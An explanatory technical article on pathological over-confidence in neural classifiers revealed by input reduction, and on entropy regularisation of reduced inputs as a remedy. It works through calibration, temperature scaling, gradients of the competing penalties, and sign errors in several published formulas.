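# Entropy regularisation on reduced inputs as a remedy for over-confident models

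## What is pathological over-confidence, and how does deleting words reveal it?

A neural classifier assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of labels for an input such as a sentence or an image. It is pathologically over-confident when it still gives one label a high probability even though most of the input is missing or has become nonsense, and a person could no longer answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They gave a model a short passage in which John Jacob Astor IV invested in a new lighting system, but Tesla used the money for experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. The researchers then deleted words from the question until only "did" remained. The model gave the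 same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

One remedy is entropy regularisation, which also trains the model on inputs with most of their words deleted and rewards it for spreading its probability evenly over the labels on those inputs. Most direct tests of this date from 2018 to 2023 and used classifiers that are small by present standards. How much the remedy can help depends on what goes wrong when a model answers a question reduced to the word "did", and the usual measures of confidence don't show that reliably.

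### Confidence, entropy and calibration

For each of its K labels a classifier computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 0.67.

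Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the labels: H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. With natural logarithms, the example has an entropy of 0.83. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11, and an even three-way split gives the maximum, log 3, or about 1.10. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but distributions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 0.69, and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has an entropy of 1.04.

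Neither number depends on whether the prediction is right. Calibration does. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as agreement between confidence and accuracy: out of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Their main measure of the departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions by confidence into bins B₁ … B_M, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

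ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. It makes the other 40 at 0.6 and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were less well calibrated than their smaller predecessors. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 5-layer network of an old design had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still describes miscalibrated models as usually over-confident. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer image classifiers on ordinary photographs and found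 them under-confident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4% because its confidence was below its accuracy.

None of this shows how a model behaves on the word "did". ECE is an average over a collection of inputs, and a model can score well on it without using the input. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that a model which returns the overall label frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If 60% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" with 0.6 confidence has an ECE of zero. Finding out which parts of an input a prediction depends on requires a different test.

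### Input reduction, step by step

The test grew out of attempts to explain predictions. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed erasing a piece of the input, or of the network's internal representation, and watching how the decision changes. Applied to single words this is the leave-one-out method. Let **x** be a sentence, y the label the model predicts for it, f(y | **x**) the probability of that label, and **x**₋ᵢ the sentence without its i-th word. The importance of the word is

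g(xᵢ | **x**) = f(y | **x**) − f(y | **x**₋ᵢ)

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 on a three-word input, and deleting the first, second or third word changes that to 0.30, 0.78 or 0.83. Each word's importance is the drop in confidence, so the importances are 0.50, 0.02 and −0.03. The important words are usually coloured in a heatmap, which is presented as the explanation. Feng and colleagues looked instead at the least important words. If the scores measure importance correctly, deleting these words should leave the ones a person would also recognise as the point of the sentence.

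Their procedure, input reduction, runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the full input and note the predicted label.
2. Compute the importance of every remaining word for that label.
3. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
4. Run the model again. If the prediction is unchanged, go back to step 2. If it has changed, stop and keep the last version that still gave the original prediction.

Computing the formula exactly takes one run of the model per word, which is slow for long sentences, so the researchers use the gradient instead. A network represents each word as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each of those numbers changes. The dot product of the embedding and the gradient estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. One forward and backward pass through the network gives this estimate for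 every word, and the researchers report that it selects the same words for removal as the exact search.

Deleting only the least important word at each step can miss a shorter remnant that a different sequence of deletions would reach. To find the shortest remnants, the paper adds a beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions and considers deleting any of the k least important words. It sets k to five because larger values gave comparable results but took more computation. The beam narrows as the text shrinks. Its size for an input of L words is max(1, min(k, L − 3)), so a ten-word question has five options per step, a six-word question has three, and a question of four words or fewer has one.

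The rule for when to stop deleting words depends on the model's own prediction, not on the correct label. In reading comprehension, the predicted stretch of text must stay exactly the same. The model is therefore right on a reduced input whenever it was right on the original. If the reduced inputs were scored against the original labels, the model would be as accurate on them as on the originals, and its high confidence might look justified. The charge of over-confidence rests instead on what a person could conclude from the remaining words.

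At each step, the procedure removes the word whose absence leaves the model's confidence highest. Sometimes the deletion even raises the confidence, as with the third word in the example above. Because the procedure searches for fragments that keep confidence high, finding one shows that such fragments exist close to an ordinary sentence, but not that the model is confident on every fragment.

### The "Broncos" question

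A complete reduction path shows the point at which the shortened input stops making sense. In this example, the passage is about two American football teams before a Super Bowl. The Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model locates its answer with two classifiers, one for the first word of the answer and one for the last, so each line of the path has two confidences.

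| Question as the model received it | Confidence in start of answer | Confidence in end of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
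| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first deletion removes "Broncos", the only word that tells the two teams apart, so the passage now contains two equally good answers. The model still answers "Stanford University", and both confidences vary by only a few hundredths over five deletions. Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout, but in the last line, where "Where" is deleted, it drops by about half, although Stanford remains the model's answer. The second line is the most damning, because the model answers a question with no subject about as confidently as the complete question.

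A heatmap of the full question would have left "Broncos" unmarked because it had the lowest importance. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* attributes this to the model, since the heatmap reports the model's behaviour accurately here. Leave-one-out fails in other cases, where the trouble appears only after several deletions. One example reduces the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" and recomputes the importances after each deletion. Once "contest" is gone, "advertisement" is the most important word. Once "QuickBooks" is gone too, "advertisement" becomes the least important and is deleted next. The paper calls this second-order sensitivity: removing a word hardly changes the prediction but rearranges the importance of the remaining words. This explains why a single heatmap can look sensible even when the reduction ends in gibberish.

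### What people can do with the remains

Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to three tasks, each with a model that was standard at the time. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the answer is a stretch of a given paragraph, and the model was DrQA's Document Reader. SNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model, BiMPM, decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In VQA, the model, Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, combines an image network with a language network to answer a question about an image. The researchers shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image whole.

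The reduced inputs were often only one or two words long. On average, 2.27 words of a SQuAD question remained, 1.50 of an SNLI hypothesis and 2.30 of a VQA question. Compared with the full inputs, average confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Some individual examples had larger drops. With a premise about a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing", and confidence in "contradiction" fell from 0.977 to 0.706. The authors also report similar results on tasks with a single text as input, such as judging the sentiment of a review.

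To check that the reduced inputs are uninformative, the researchers took 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the full versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a separate comparison, workers saw the original alongside two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

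| Task | People's score on full inputs | People's score on reduced inputs | Choice of reduced over random version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The other scores are the percentage of correct answers. The model itself got all of these examples right, before and after reduction, because of how the researchers picked and shortened them.

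People's accuracy clearly collapses on SQuAD, VQA and entailment, but the neutral and contradiction results are weaker evidence. A person who cannot relate the bare word "dancing" to the premise has good reason to choose "neutral", which is wrong for an entailment pair and right for a neutral one. This may be why the neutral score hardly moved. On contradictions, people still scored 60.60%, compared with 33% for blind guessing among three labels. Some of these fragments carry a hint. For example, one premise describes a man in a black shirt playing a guitar, and the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" shrinks to "blue", from which most people would guess "contradiction". In the preference test, people showed little preference between the algorithm's reduced inputs and randomly reduced ones on SQuAD and two of the three SNLI classes. They leaned towards the algorithm's version on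 VQA and the random one on entailment.

The remnants also carry over from one model to another. The researchers took fifty SNLI inputs from each class that had been reduced using BiMPM and ran them through the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different design. It made the same prediction as BiMPM 81.3% of the time. The sample is small, with 150 inputs and one pair of models, but the rate is far too high for the remnants to be quirks of one network's weights.

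Both text models were built without the large-scale pretraining on general text that soon became standard, but pretrained models show the same problem. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) applied the same test to BERT and XLNet, two pretrained language models further trained on six question-answering datasets. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 2.32 with BERT and 2.65 with XLNet. On Natural Questions, another of the datasets, the average fell from 9.17 tokens to 1.22 and 1.26. In 85% of the SQuAD cases, BERT was more confident on the shortened question than on the full one. Part of that increase arises because the procedure keeps the most confident option at each step, but a model that needed the question could not have been confident on so many of those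 options.

The most common remnant on SQuAD was the empty string, which occurred in 40% of cases. The model picked out the same stretch of the paragraph even with no question at all. People found the exact answer 32% of the time when given remnants from BERT and 26% when given those from XLNet, compared with 17% for questions shortened at random, so the remnants are a little better than noise to a human reader. Two copies of the model trained from different random starting points produced remnants with an overlap of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random deletions, so the remnants are not noise from training either.

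### Why the confidence stays high

Before anyone made such inputs from text, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named them rubbish examples, meaning inputs that a person would assign to none of the classes. If a classifier's probabilities must sum to one over real classes, they would prefer its output on rubbish examples to be nearly uniform, which means high entropy. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the images, and its average confidence on those images was 92.8%. In the same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for the worst cases with evolutionary and gradient methods. They produced images that no person could recognise but that networks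 labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

Feng and colleagues regard reduced inputs as rubbish examples in text, and they begin their explanation with the training objective. Maximum-likelihood training maximises the sum of log f(y | **x**) over the training examples. Each term keeps growing until the probability of the correct label reaches 1. Moving that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on the example from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the prediction was already right. The sum includes no inputs that lack an answer, so training does not penalise high confidence on a reduced input such as "did".

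Overfitting is another possible explanation. Guo and colleagues observed that a network which already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. In a late phase of training on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so the network classified more examples correctly but its probabilities became less accurate. If late overfitting caused the over-confidence on reduced inputs, a model saved early in training should not have the problem. Feng and colleagues tested this by running input reduction on copies of DrQA saved after each epoch (a full pass through the training data), and the earlier copies gave similar results. They concluded that stopping training earlier would not solve the problem and that the training objective needs to deal with uncertainty explicitly. They then fine-tuned the model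 towards high entropy on reduced inputs, and the inputs left after reduction became longer.

The explanation doesn't account for why the default should be high confidence rather than low. For images, Goodfellow and his co-authors point to linearity. In a linear model the logits grow with distance from the origin, so an input far from the training data gets a more extreme prediction than one nearby. With two labels, a logit difference of 2 means a confidence of 0.88, and doubling the input doubles the difference to 4 and raises the confidence to 0.98. They found that networks built from units that respond only near a stored point did not make confident predictions on noise. Linearity fits large-magnitude noise better than it fits a question with missing words, which, if anything, gives the model less to add up. Feng and colleagues stress that random-noise images lie far outside the training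 data, while "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is one word away from a valid question.

Longpre and colleagues doubt the diagnosis. Earlier work had found pretrained models to be better calibrated and better at flagging unusual inputs, so if poor calibration were the cause, BERT and XLNet should have produced longer and more readable remnants than DrQA, but they did not. This counts heavily against the view that reduced inputs are a by-product of the general miscalibration that ECE measures. It counts less against the argument from the training objective, because fine-tuning BERT only on answerable questions does not teach it to be any less certain than DrQA about a remnant like "did". Longpre and colleagues suggest that the remnants contain real, transferable signals that people cannot read. The empty strings fit a related possibility, that the paragraph alone is often enough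 to identify the answer.

### Why temperature scaling does not help

For ordinary over-confidence there is a cheap and effective correction. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant T before the softmax:

p = softmax(**z** / T)

One fits T on held-out labelled examples by minimising the same log-likelihood loss as in training, without changing the network. Dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by T = 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. On the 110-layer network that had an ECE of 16.53%, Guo and colleagues reduced it to 1.26% by fitting T alone.

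Temperature scaling cannot correct over-confidence on reduced inputs, as Feng and colleagues remark, because it adjusts the whole distribution of confidences and not individual values. If a valid question **x** and its remnant **x̃** produce the same logits, then **z**(**x**) / T = **z**(**x̃**) / T for every T, so their outputs are always identical. Near-identical logits cause almost the same problem. In a two-label problem, for example, logit differences of 2.2 for the full question and 2.3 for the remnant give confidences of 0.90 and 0.91. Setting T = 2 lowers them to 0.75 and 0.76. Lowering the remnant's confidence to 0.55 requires a T of about 11.5, which lowers the full question's confidence to 0.55 as well. With two labels, if the remnant starts with higher confidence than the full question, no temperature can reverse that order.

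In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) later showed that, for any fixed input, entropy rises steadily with temperature, and that the rescaled distribution is the closest one to the original with the required entropy. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a prediction. A linear correction with more parameters could treat inputs differently, but it would risk changing some predictions and would still map equal logits to equal outputs. They mention extensions that use a second neural network to compute a separate temperature for each input. Such a network could distinguish "did" from the full question if it received the words as well as the logits, but it would need examples where low confidence is correct, and an ordinary held-out set has none.

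Experiments on images confirm the dependence on the held-out set. Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on ordinary pictures and tested it on 80 kinds and degrees of distortion. ECE was low for mild distortion and rose markedly as the distortion grew. When they gave digit classifiers images from an unrelated dataset, most methods, including temperature scaling, produced low entropy and high confidence. In a similar test with colour photographs, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of the methods compared, but a T above 1 tends to raise entropy on any input, valid or not. For the newer under-confident classifiers, the fitted T has to sharpen the probabilities instead. Hekler and colleagues found that, compared with no correction, this raised the ECE of one such model, EVA, by 0.018 to 0.034 on severely corrupted photographs. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) tested language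 models on sentences made meaningless by scrambling and reports that calibration did not improve their response to invalid inputs.

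## How does the entropy term change what a model learns?

Ordinary training data lack examples on which low confidence is correct, and entropy regularisation adds them. Feng and colleagues used the remnants from input reduction as these examples.

### The objective

Let D be the training set of inputs x with labels y, and let X̃ be the negative set, the inputs on which the model should be unsure. As a loss to minimise, the objective is

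L = −(1/|D|) Σ log f(y | x) − λ · (1/|X̃|) Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The sum over D gives the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the correct labels. The sum over X̃ gives the mean entropy on the negative set. This term has a minus sign, so the loss also falls as the model spreads its probability more evenly on those inputs. The researcher chooses λ, a positive number that weights the entropy term.

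In the SNLI example of the dancing couple, the model's confidence in "contradiction" was 0.977 on the full hypothesis, which gives a loss of −log 0.977, or 0.023. On the reduced input "dancing", its confidence was 0.706. If the other two labels share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.81, and with λ = 0.1 the total loss is 0.023 − 0.081 = −0.058. Making the output on "dancing" uniform would raise the entropy to 1.10 and lower the total loss to −0.087.

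In reading comprehension, the labels are positions in the paragraph. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) treats the start and end of the answer as independent and adds their entropies, because listing every valid stretch of text would take too much computation. With 150 positions, the maximum total entropy is 2 × log 150, or about 10. A model at this maximum has no preferred answer, but it still returns whichever stretch scores highest. To make it decline, a user must set a minimum confidence or train it with an extra "invalid" label.

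### The training procedure

Feng and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Train the model in the ordinary way.
2. Run input reduction with beam search on every training example.
3. Collect the shortest remnants as the negative set. If several remnants of one example tie for the shortest length, keep them all.
4. Fine-tune the trained model on ordinary examples for accuracy and on the negative set for entropy.
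5. Run input reduction again with the fine-tuned model, on validation examples, and see what remains.

The fine-tuning alternates between two batches of ordinary examples and two batches drawn at random from the negative set. Each kind of batch has its own copy of Adam, a standard method for updating weights. The learning rate is 0.0002 and λ is 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI, and both are 0.0001 for VQA. Such small values of λ need not make the entropy term weak, because Adam divides each update by the recent typical size of the gradient. If λ multiplies the entropy before that division, most of its effect cancels.

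The negative set contains only the final input from each reduction path. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is already unanswerable, but it is an intermediate step, so the model never trains on it. The model's confidence on that question changes only if the effect of training on shorter remnants generalises to it. The set is also generated using the model before fine-tuning. Once the weights change, different fragments may keep confidence high, which is why the last step repeats the search.

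Other researchers keep the objective but build the negative set differently. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, sample half of the training examples and scramble each one in nine ways. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, add one copy of each example with its words in random order. Shinoda and colleagues delete function words, delete the question, shuffle words or shuffle sentences, and give each kind of change its own λ when they combine them. Of these sets, only part of Gupta's depends on a search through the model's gradients.

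### Check the sign before using a published formula

Several papers print this objective in a form that would have the opposite effect if implemented literally. Feng and colleagues write it as a quantity to maximise, so the log-likelihood and the entropy both have a plus sign. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, turn it into a loss, put a minus sign before the entropy, and explain the change in a footnote.

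Sinha and colleagues write their objective as the "argmin" of the log-likelihood plus the entropy, but this sum should be maximised. Minimising it would push the probability of the correct label towards zero. Their model kept its accuracy, so their code cannot have minimised it.

Gupta and colleagues give the training loss as cross-entropy plus λ times H, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities on invalid examples. Minimising this loss would make the model more certain about invalid examples such as scrambled sentences. Their appendix refers to the same equation without redefining H. Since they report that uncertainty on invalid inputs rose, the formula is probably missing a minus sign.

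Shinoda and colleagues have the right sign, but their printed formula for entropy includes only the term −p log p for the annotated answer, not the sum over all candidates. That term can't exceed 0.37, and they report entropies of up to 11.9, so they must have computed the full sum.

### How hard each term pushes on the logits

A network learns by following gradients, so the effect of the entropy term depends on its gradient with respect to the logits. The derivative of H with respect to one probability pᵢ is −(log pᵢ + 1). The softmax links each probability to every logit: the derivative of pᵢ with respect to zₖ is pₖ(1 − pₖ) when i = k and −pᵢpₖ otherwise. Multiplying the two and adding over all labels gives

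∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

The quantity −log pₖ measures how surprising label k would be, and the entropy H is the average surprise. Raising the entropy therefore lowers the logits of labels that are less surprising than average and raises the others, each in proportion to its probability.

There is another natural way to train a model towards an even spread. One can treat the uniform distribution u, which gives each label 1/K, as the correct answer and minimise the cross-entropy to it:

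H(u, p) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

The gradient of this loss is

∂H(u, p)/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1/K

An output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.112. The entropy gradient on the top logit is −0.98 × (−0.020 + 0.112) = −0.090, so raising the entropy pushes that logit down. Minimising cross-entropy to the uniform distribution pushes it down more strongly, with a gradient of 0.98 − 0.333, or about 0.65. The next table compares this output with a less certain one and a more certain one, before multiplying by λ.

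| Output | Entropy | Downward push on top logit: entropy | Downward push on top logit: cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.67 |

The two methods are similar for a moderately confident output but differ by a factor of more than 600 for an almost certain one. The entropy term is weakest where the model's confidence is least justified.

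When the remaining labels are equally likely, the push for the top label simplifies to p(1 − p)d, where p is the confidence and d is the gap between the top logit and the others. Between the second and third rows of the table, the gap grows from 4.6 to 9.9, but 1 − p shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0001, so the push falls. With three labels, the push peaks at about 0.34, when the confidence is about 0.77.

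If each training step changed the three logits directly by the full gradient, minimising cross-entropy to the uniform distribution would lower the model's confidence from 0.9999 to below 0.98 in six steps, while maximising entropy would take roughly 750.

In a real network, all inputs share the same weights, so a change that lowers confidence on one remnant may lower it on others. Adam also scales up the updates when gradients are small throughout. But it works on the combined gradient of a batch, so it can't correct the imbalance between remnants within that batch. The entropy term's gradient on the top logit is about 340 times as large for a remnant at 0.77 as for one at 0.9999, so the updates mostly follow the remnants on which the model is already less confident.

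The model's confidence in the "did" example is 0.91, which is still in the range where the entropy term works well. Later classifiers are often more confident. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi show a two-label fact-checking example in which the model's confidence on the remnant is 0.999. At that confidence, the push from the entropy term is 0.007, while the push from cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is 0.499.

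### Two directions of the same distance

Both methods measure how far the output is from the uniform distribution, and they do it with the same tool, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions a and b it is

KL(a‖b) = Σₖ aₖ log(aₖ / bₖ)

It is zero when a and b are equal and positive otherwise, and exchanging a and b usually changes its value. With the uniform distribution in one position and the model's output in the other, it becomes

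KL(p‖u) = log K − H(p)

KL(u‖p) = H(u, p) − log K

Since log K is a constant, maximising entropy is the same as minimising KL(p‖u), and minimising cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is the same as minimising KL(u‖p). The formulas also explain why the entropy term's push weakens as the model becomes more certain. KL(p‖u) can't exceed log K, which is 1.10 for three labels, and it is already 0.99 at a confidence of 0.98. KL(u‖p) has no upper limit, and it rises from 1.98 at a confidence of 0.98 to 5.50 at 0.9999.

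The two also differ when the model gives one label almost no probability and splits the rest evenly between the others. Suppose two labels get almost exactly 0.5 each and the third gets 0.000001. The entropy gradient is close to zero for all three, so training stalls. Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution pushes the third logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.33. Whether that helps depends on whether the fragment really excludes the third label.

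Kruengkrai and Yamagishi add the two directions together. The result is the Jeffreys divergence, which treats p and u symmetrically:

J(u‖p) = KL(u‖p) + KL(p‖u) = H(u, p) − H(p)

The combined penalty's push on the top logit is the sum of the other two penalties' pushes. It is 0.74 at a confidence of 0.98 and 0.67 at 0.9999, so it doesn't fade as confidence rises. All three penalties were tested on reduced inputs, with the weight for each chosen from 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. On an input from the negative set, all three are smallest when the model predicts the uniform distribution. They differ in how fast they move the model towards that distribution and in what the model loses when its weights must also serve ordinary inputs.

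### The same penalties on ordinary inputs

All of these penalties already existed as ways of training on ordinary, complete inputs. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract β times the entropy from the usual loss on each labelled example:

L = −log f(y | x) − β H(f(· | x))

This is called the confidence penalty. It has almost the same form as the objective for reduced inputs, but both terms apply to the same input x, so the model must make the correct label probable while keeping some probability on the others. The penalty was intended to improve accuracy on new data. On MNIST, for instance, the test error was 1.17% with the confidence penalty and 1.28% with dropout, another common method of reducing overfitting, each with a margin of 0.06 percentage points.

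Their reason for wanting entropy doesn't apply to rubbish examples. They argue that a classifier shown a picture of a BMW should give "Audi" a higher probability than "carrot", because the probabilities of wrong labels reflect what the network has learnt about which classes resemble each other. They therefore want entropy that preserves these differences, not a uniform output. A remnant such as "did" gives no basis for ranking the wrong answers, so a uniform output is a sensible target for it.

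Pereyra and colleagues also consider changing the strength of the penalty during training, because a penalty on confidence can slow learning early on, while overfitting happens late. One option is to increase β gradually. Another is to penalise an output only if its entropy is below a threshold Γ, by adding β · max(0, Γ − H) to the loss. (The published formula subtracts this term, which would reward low entropy.) The threshold sped up convergence in early experiments, but Pereyra and colleagues mostly used the penalty without it because that did about as well.

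Label smoothing instead changes the training target from the original one-label distribution q to (1 − ε)q + εu, where u is the uniform distribution and ε is a small number. With three labels and ε = 0.1, the target becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). Kruengkrai and Yamagishi show that the resulting loss, once rescaled, equals the usual loss plus β · H(u, p), where p is the model's prediction and β = ε/(1 − ε). Since H(u, p) differs from KL(u‖p) only by a constant, label smoothing is equivalent to a KL(u‖p) penalty on ordinary inputs, whereas the confidence penalty uses KL(p‖u).

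They plotted both terms over ten epochs of training on COVIDFACT, a set of claims about COVID-19, with β = 0.1. The two started close together, because an untrained model's output is nearly uniform. As the model became more certain, H(p) fell towards zero and H(u, p) rose. They conclude that the confidence penalty has a heavy effect at the start and a weak one at the end. The gradients above fit the weak effect at the end but not the heavy one at the start, because the entropy's gradient is zero at a uniform output, even though the entropy itself is largest there.

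For ordinary inputs one can calculate where the penalty stops the model. If the confidence in the correct label is p, cross-entropy pushes its logit up with a strength of 1 − p, and the entropy term pushes it down with λp(1 − p)d. Both fade at the same rate as p approaches 1, and they balance when λpd = 1. Writing d in terms of p gives

λ = 1 / (p · log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)))

In *Maximum Entropy Regularization and Chinese Text Recognition* (2020), Cheng, Xu and colleagues derived an equivalent formula and checked it on photographs of 3,665 different Chinese characters. They trained a network with several values of λ and used the final training loss to calculate the probability of the correct character.

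| λ | Predicted probability of correct character (%) | Measured probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.00 | 90.57 |
| 0.2 | 58.50 | 55.26 |
| 0.7 | 20.80 | 18.43 |

The measured values are a little lower than predicted, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to an imperfect fit. The effect of λ depends heavily on the number of labels. With three labels, a λ of 0.2 stops the model at about 0.99, compared with 0.585 for 3,665 characters. A value that suits a three-way entailment task may therefore be far too strong for a task with thousands of answers.

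Neither the confidence penalty nor label smoothing trains the model to treat a full question and its remnant differently. They can make it less certain overall, as temperature scaling does, but they add no inputs on which it should be less certain than usual. Label smoothing was one of the calibration methods that did not help Gupta and colleagues' models with scrambled sentences.

### Why adversarial training is a different remedy

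Feng and colleagues compare their method to adversarial training, which also adds altered inputs to the training set. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model switch to a wrong answer. Adversarial training teaches the model to keep its original answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2020) writes the objective in this form, where ℓ is the loss on one example:

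α · ℓ(x, y) + (1 − α) · max ℓ(x′, y)

The maximum is taken over every altered input x′ within a distance ε of x, and α divides the weight between original and altered inputs, which share the label y. The model is therefore trained to predict y even under the small change that increases the loss most. Entropy regularisation on reduced inputs instead uses a large change that leaves the model's prediction the same, and trains the model to give up that prediction on the reduced input.

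*Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* combines the two by replacing ℓ with cross-entropy minus λ times entropy, on both the original and the altered input. This loss still trains the model to prefer the correct label on the altered image, only with less certainty, so the model does not learn that some images have no correct label.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a language system should both keep its answer after a small change and reject an input after a large, destructive one. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how destructive a change is. Deleting "the" from the question about the Broncos leaves its meaning intact, but deleting "Broncos" makes it unanswerable. Counting every one-word deletion as small would train the model to answer both versions. Input reduction avoids this problem for most examples by deleting words until very few are left, but then the training set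 contains no borderline cases.

### What λ trades off

Suppose the model can't tell a full question from its remnant and gives both the same output p. The loss on the pair is then −log p_y − λH(p), which is the confidence penalty. The balance formula therefore applies, and with three labels the model's confidence in the correct answer would settle at the values below for both inputs.

| λ | Shared confidence if the model cannot separate the pair | Most that full separation can gain on the remnant (λ log 3) |
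|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 5.49 |

If the model can tell the full question from the remnant, it can be certain on the full question and uniform on the remnant, which lowers the loss by up to λ log K compared with being certain on both. Training therefore pushes the model to find some difference between complete and reduced inputs.

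If λ is too small, becoming uncertain on a remnant barely lowers the loss. At λ = 0.1, going from full certainty to a uniform output on one remnant lowers the loss by 0.11, which is comparable to the 0.095 from raising the probability of a correct label from 0.90 to 0.99. At 0.001, the same change on the remnant lowers the loss by only 0.0011, and training on a single combined loss could leave the model certain on remnants. Even at 0.1, a model that hasn't yet separated the pair can stay almost certain on both for a long time, because the gradient is weak at high confidence.

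If λ is too large, the model becomes less certain about ordinary inputs that resemble the negative set. In the calculation, the correct label always stays the most probable, but its margin shrinks as λ grows, and an actual network has to fit many thousands of inputs with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 5, found that large ones tended to reduce accuracy on ordinary sentences, and settled on 0.1.

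Adding more invalid inputs can have the same effect as raising λ. Nine scrambled versions of half the training examples make 4.5 invalid inputs for every ordinary one. If the loss sums the entropies instead of averaging them, a λ of 0.1 acts like 0.45. Gupta and colleagues found that when they used too many invalid examples made by the gradient-based methods, the model sometimes stopped learning and predicted the same class for everything. They solved this by using fewer such examples. They report the problem for training on invalid inputs in general, so it may not be specific to the entropy term.

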